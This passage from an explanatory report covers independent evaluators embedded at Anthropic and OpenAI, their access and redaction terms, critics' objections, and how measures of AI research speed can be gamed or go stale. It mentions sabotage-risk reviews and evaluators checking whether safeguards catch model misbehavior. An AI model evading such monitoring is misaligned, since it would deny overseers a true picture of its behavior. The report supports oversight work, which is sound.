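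Delaney and colleagues propose countering developers' temptation to reassure by having them give the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain any evidence they left out. Readers could then tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. But the developer would still be arguing that its own model is safe, so an independent reader helps. For example, after reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR expected the company to change the public version.

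### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access", as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff received company equipment and desks and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto publication.

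OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They study how models behave and whether safeguards catch misbehavior. None of them is assigned to measure research speed, so the program may do little to help outsiders judge OpenAI's pace.

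Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so, but readers would not learn what the employee had said.

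Transluce's six-week pilot with OpenAI begins in early December. Its staff will be able to use at least one unreleased model, but the agreement prevents them from publishing results about such models. The staff can still describe those results to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full findings. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not "employee-like".

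Critics made the same complaint about the whole program. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks employees "help you find your blind spots". That help is important for avoiding mirror imaging, because evaluators may not know which questions to ask about an unfamiliar way of working. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

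METR's work at Anthropic gave the public a better-informed estimate of research speed, but nobody knows yet whether it was more accurate. Evaluators could make such estimates testable by recording dated predictions, such as what the company's benchmark scores will be in a year. If the company considers the predictions too revealing, an independent body could keep them sealed until the date has passed.

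### Gaming, dependence and stale measures

Companies can game a measure without reporting anything false. A company that feared regulation could count every task a person approved as human work, while one that wanted to impress investors could count the same tasks as AI work. Chan and colleagues recommend using several metrics together, which makes this harder. For example, a company that reported little automation would have to explain why if many of its chips were running agents. Outside reviewers may also miss deliberate deception. After publishing its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR conceded that its practices at the time would not have held up against a developer trying to game them.

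Access can also make evaluators dependent on the company. OpenAI approves Transluce's embedded staff and decides on each request for further access, and the two organizations have not settled the details of a larger assessment planned for early 2027. Transluce takes no payment and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down.

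Even an honestly reported measure can stop working as research changes. Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests that the tests could no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. Surveys can become outdated less noticeably, because researchers may stop reporting the time AI saves on a task once they no longer consider the task part of their job. Evaluators will have to replace such measures. They can avoid mistaking a change in the measure for a change in the pace of research by running the old and new versions side by side for a few months.
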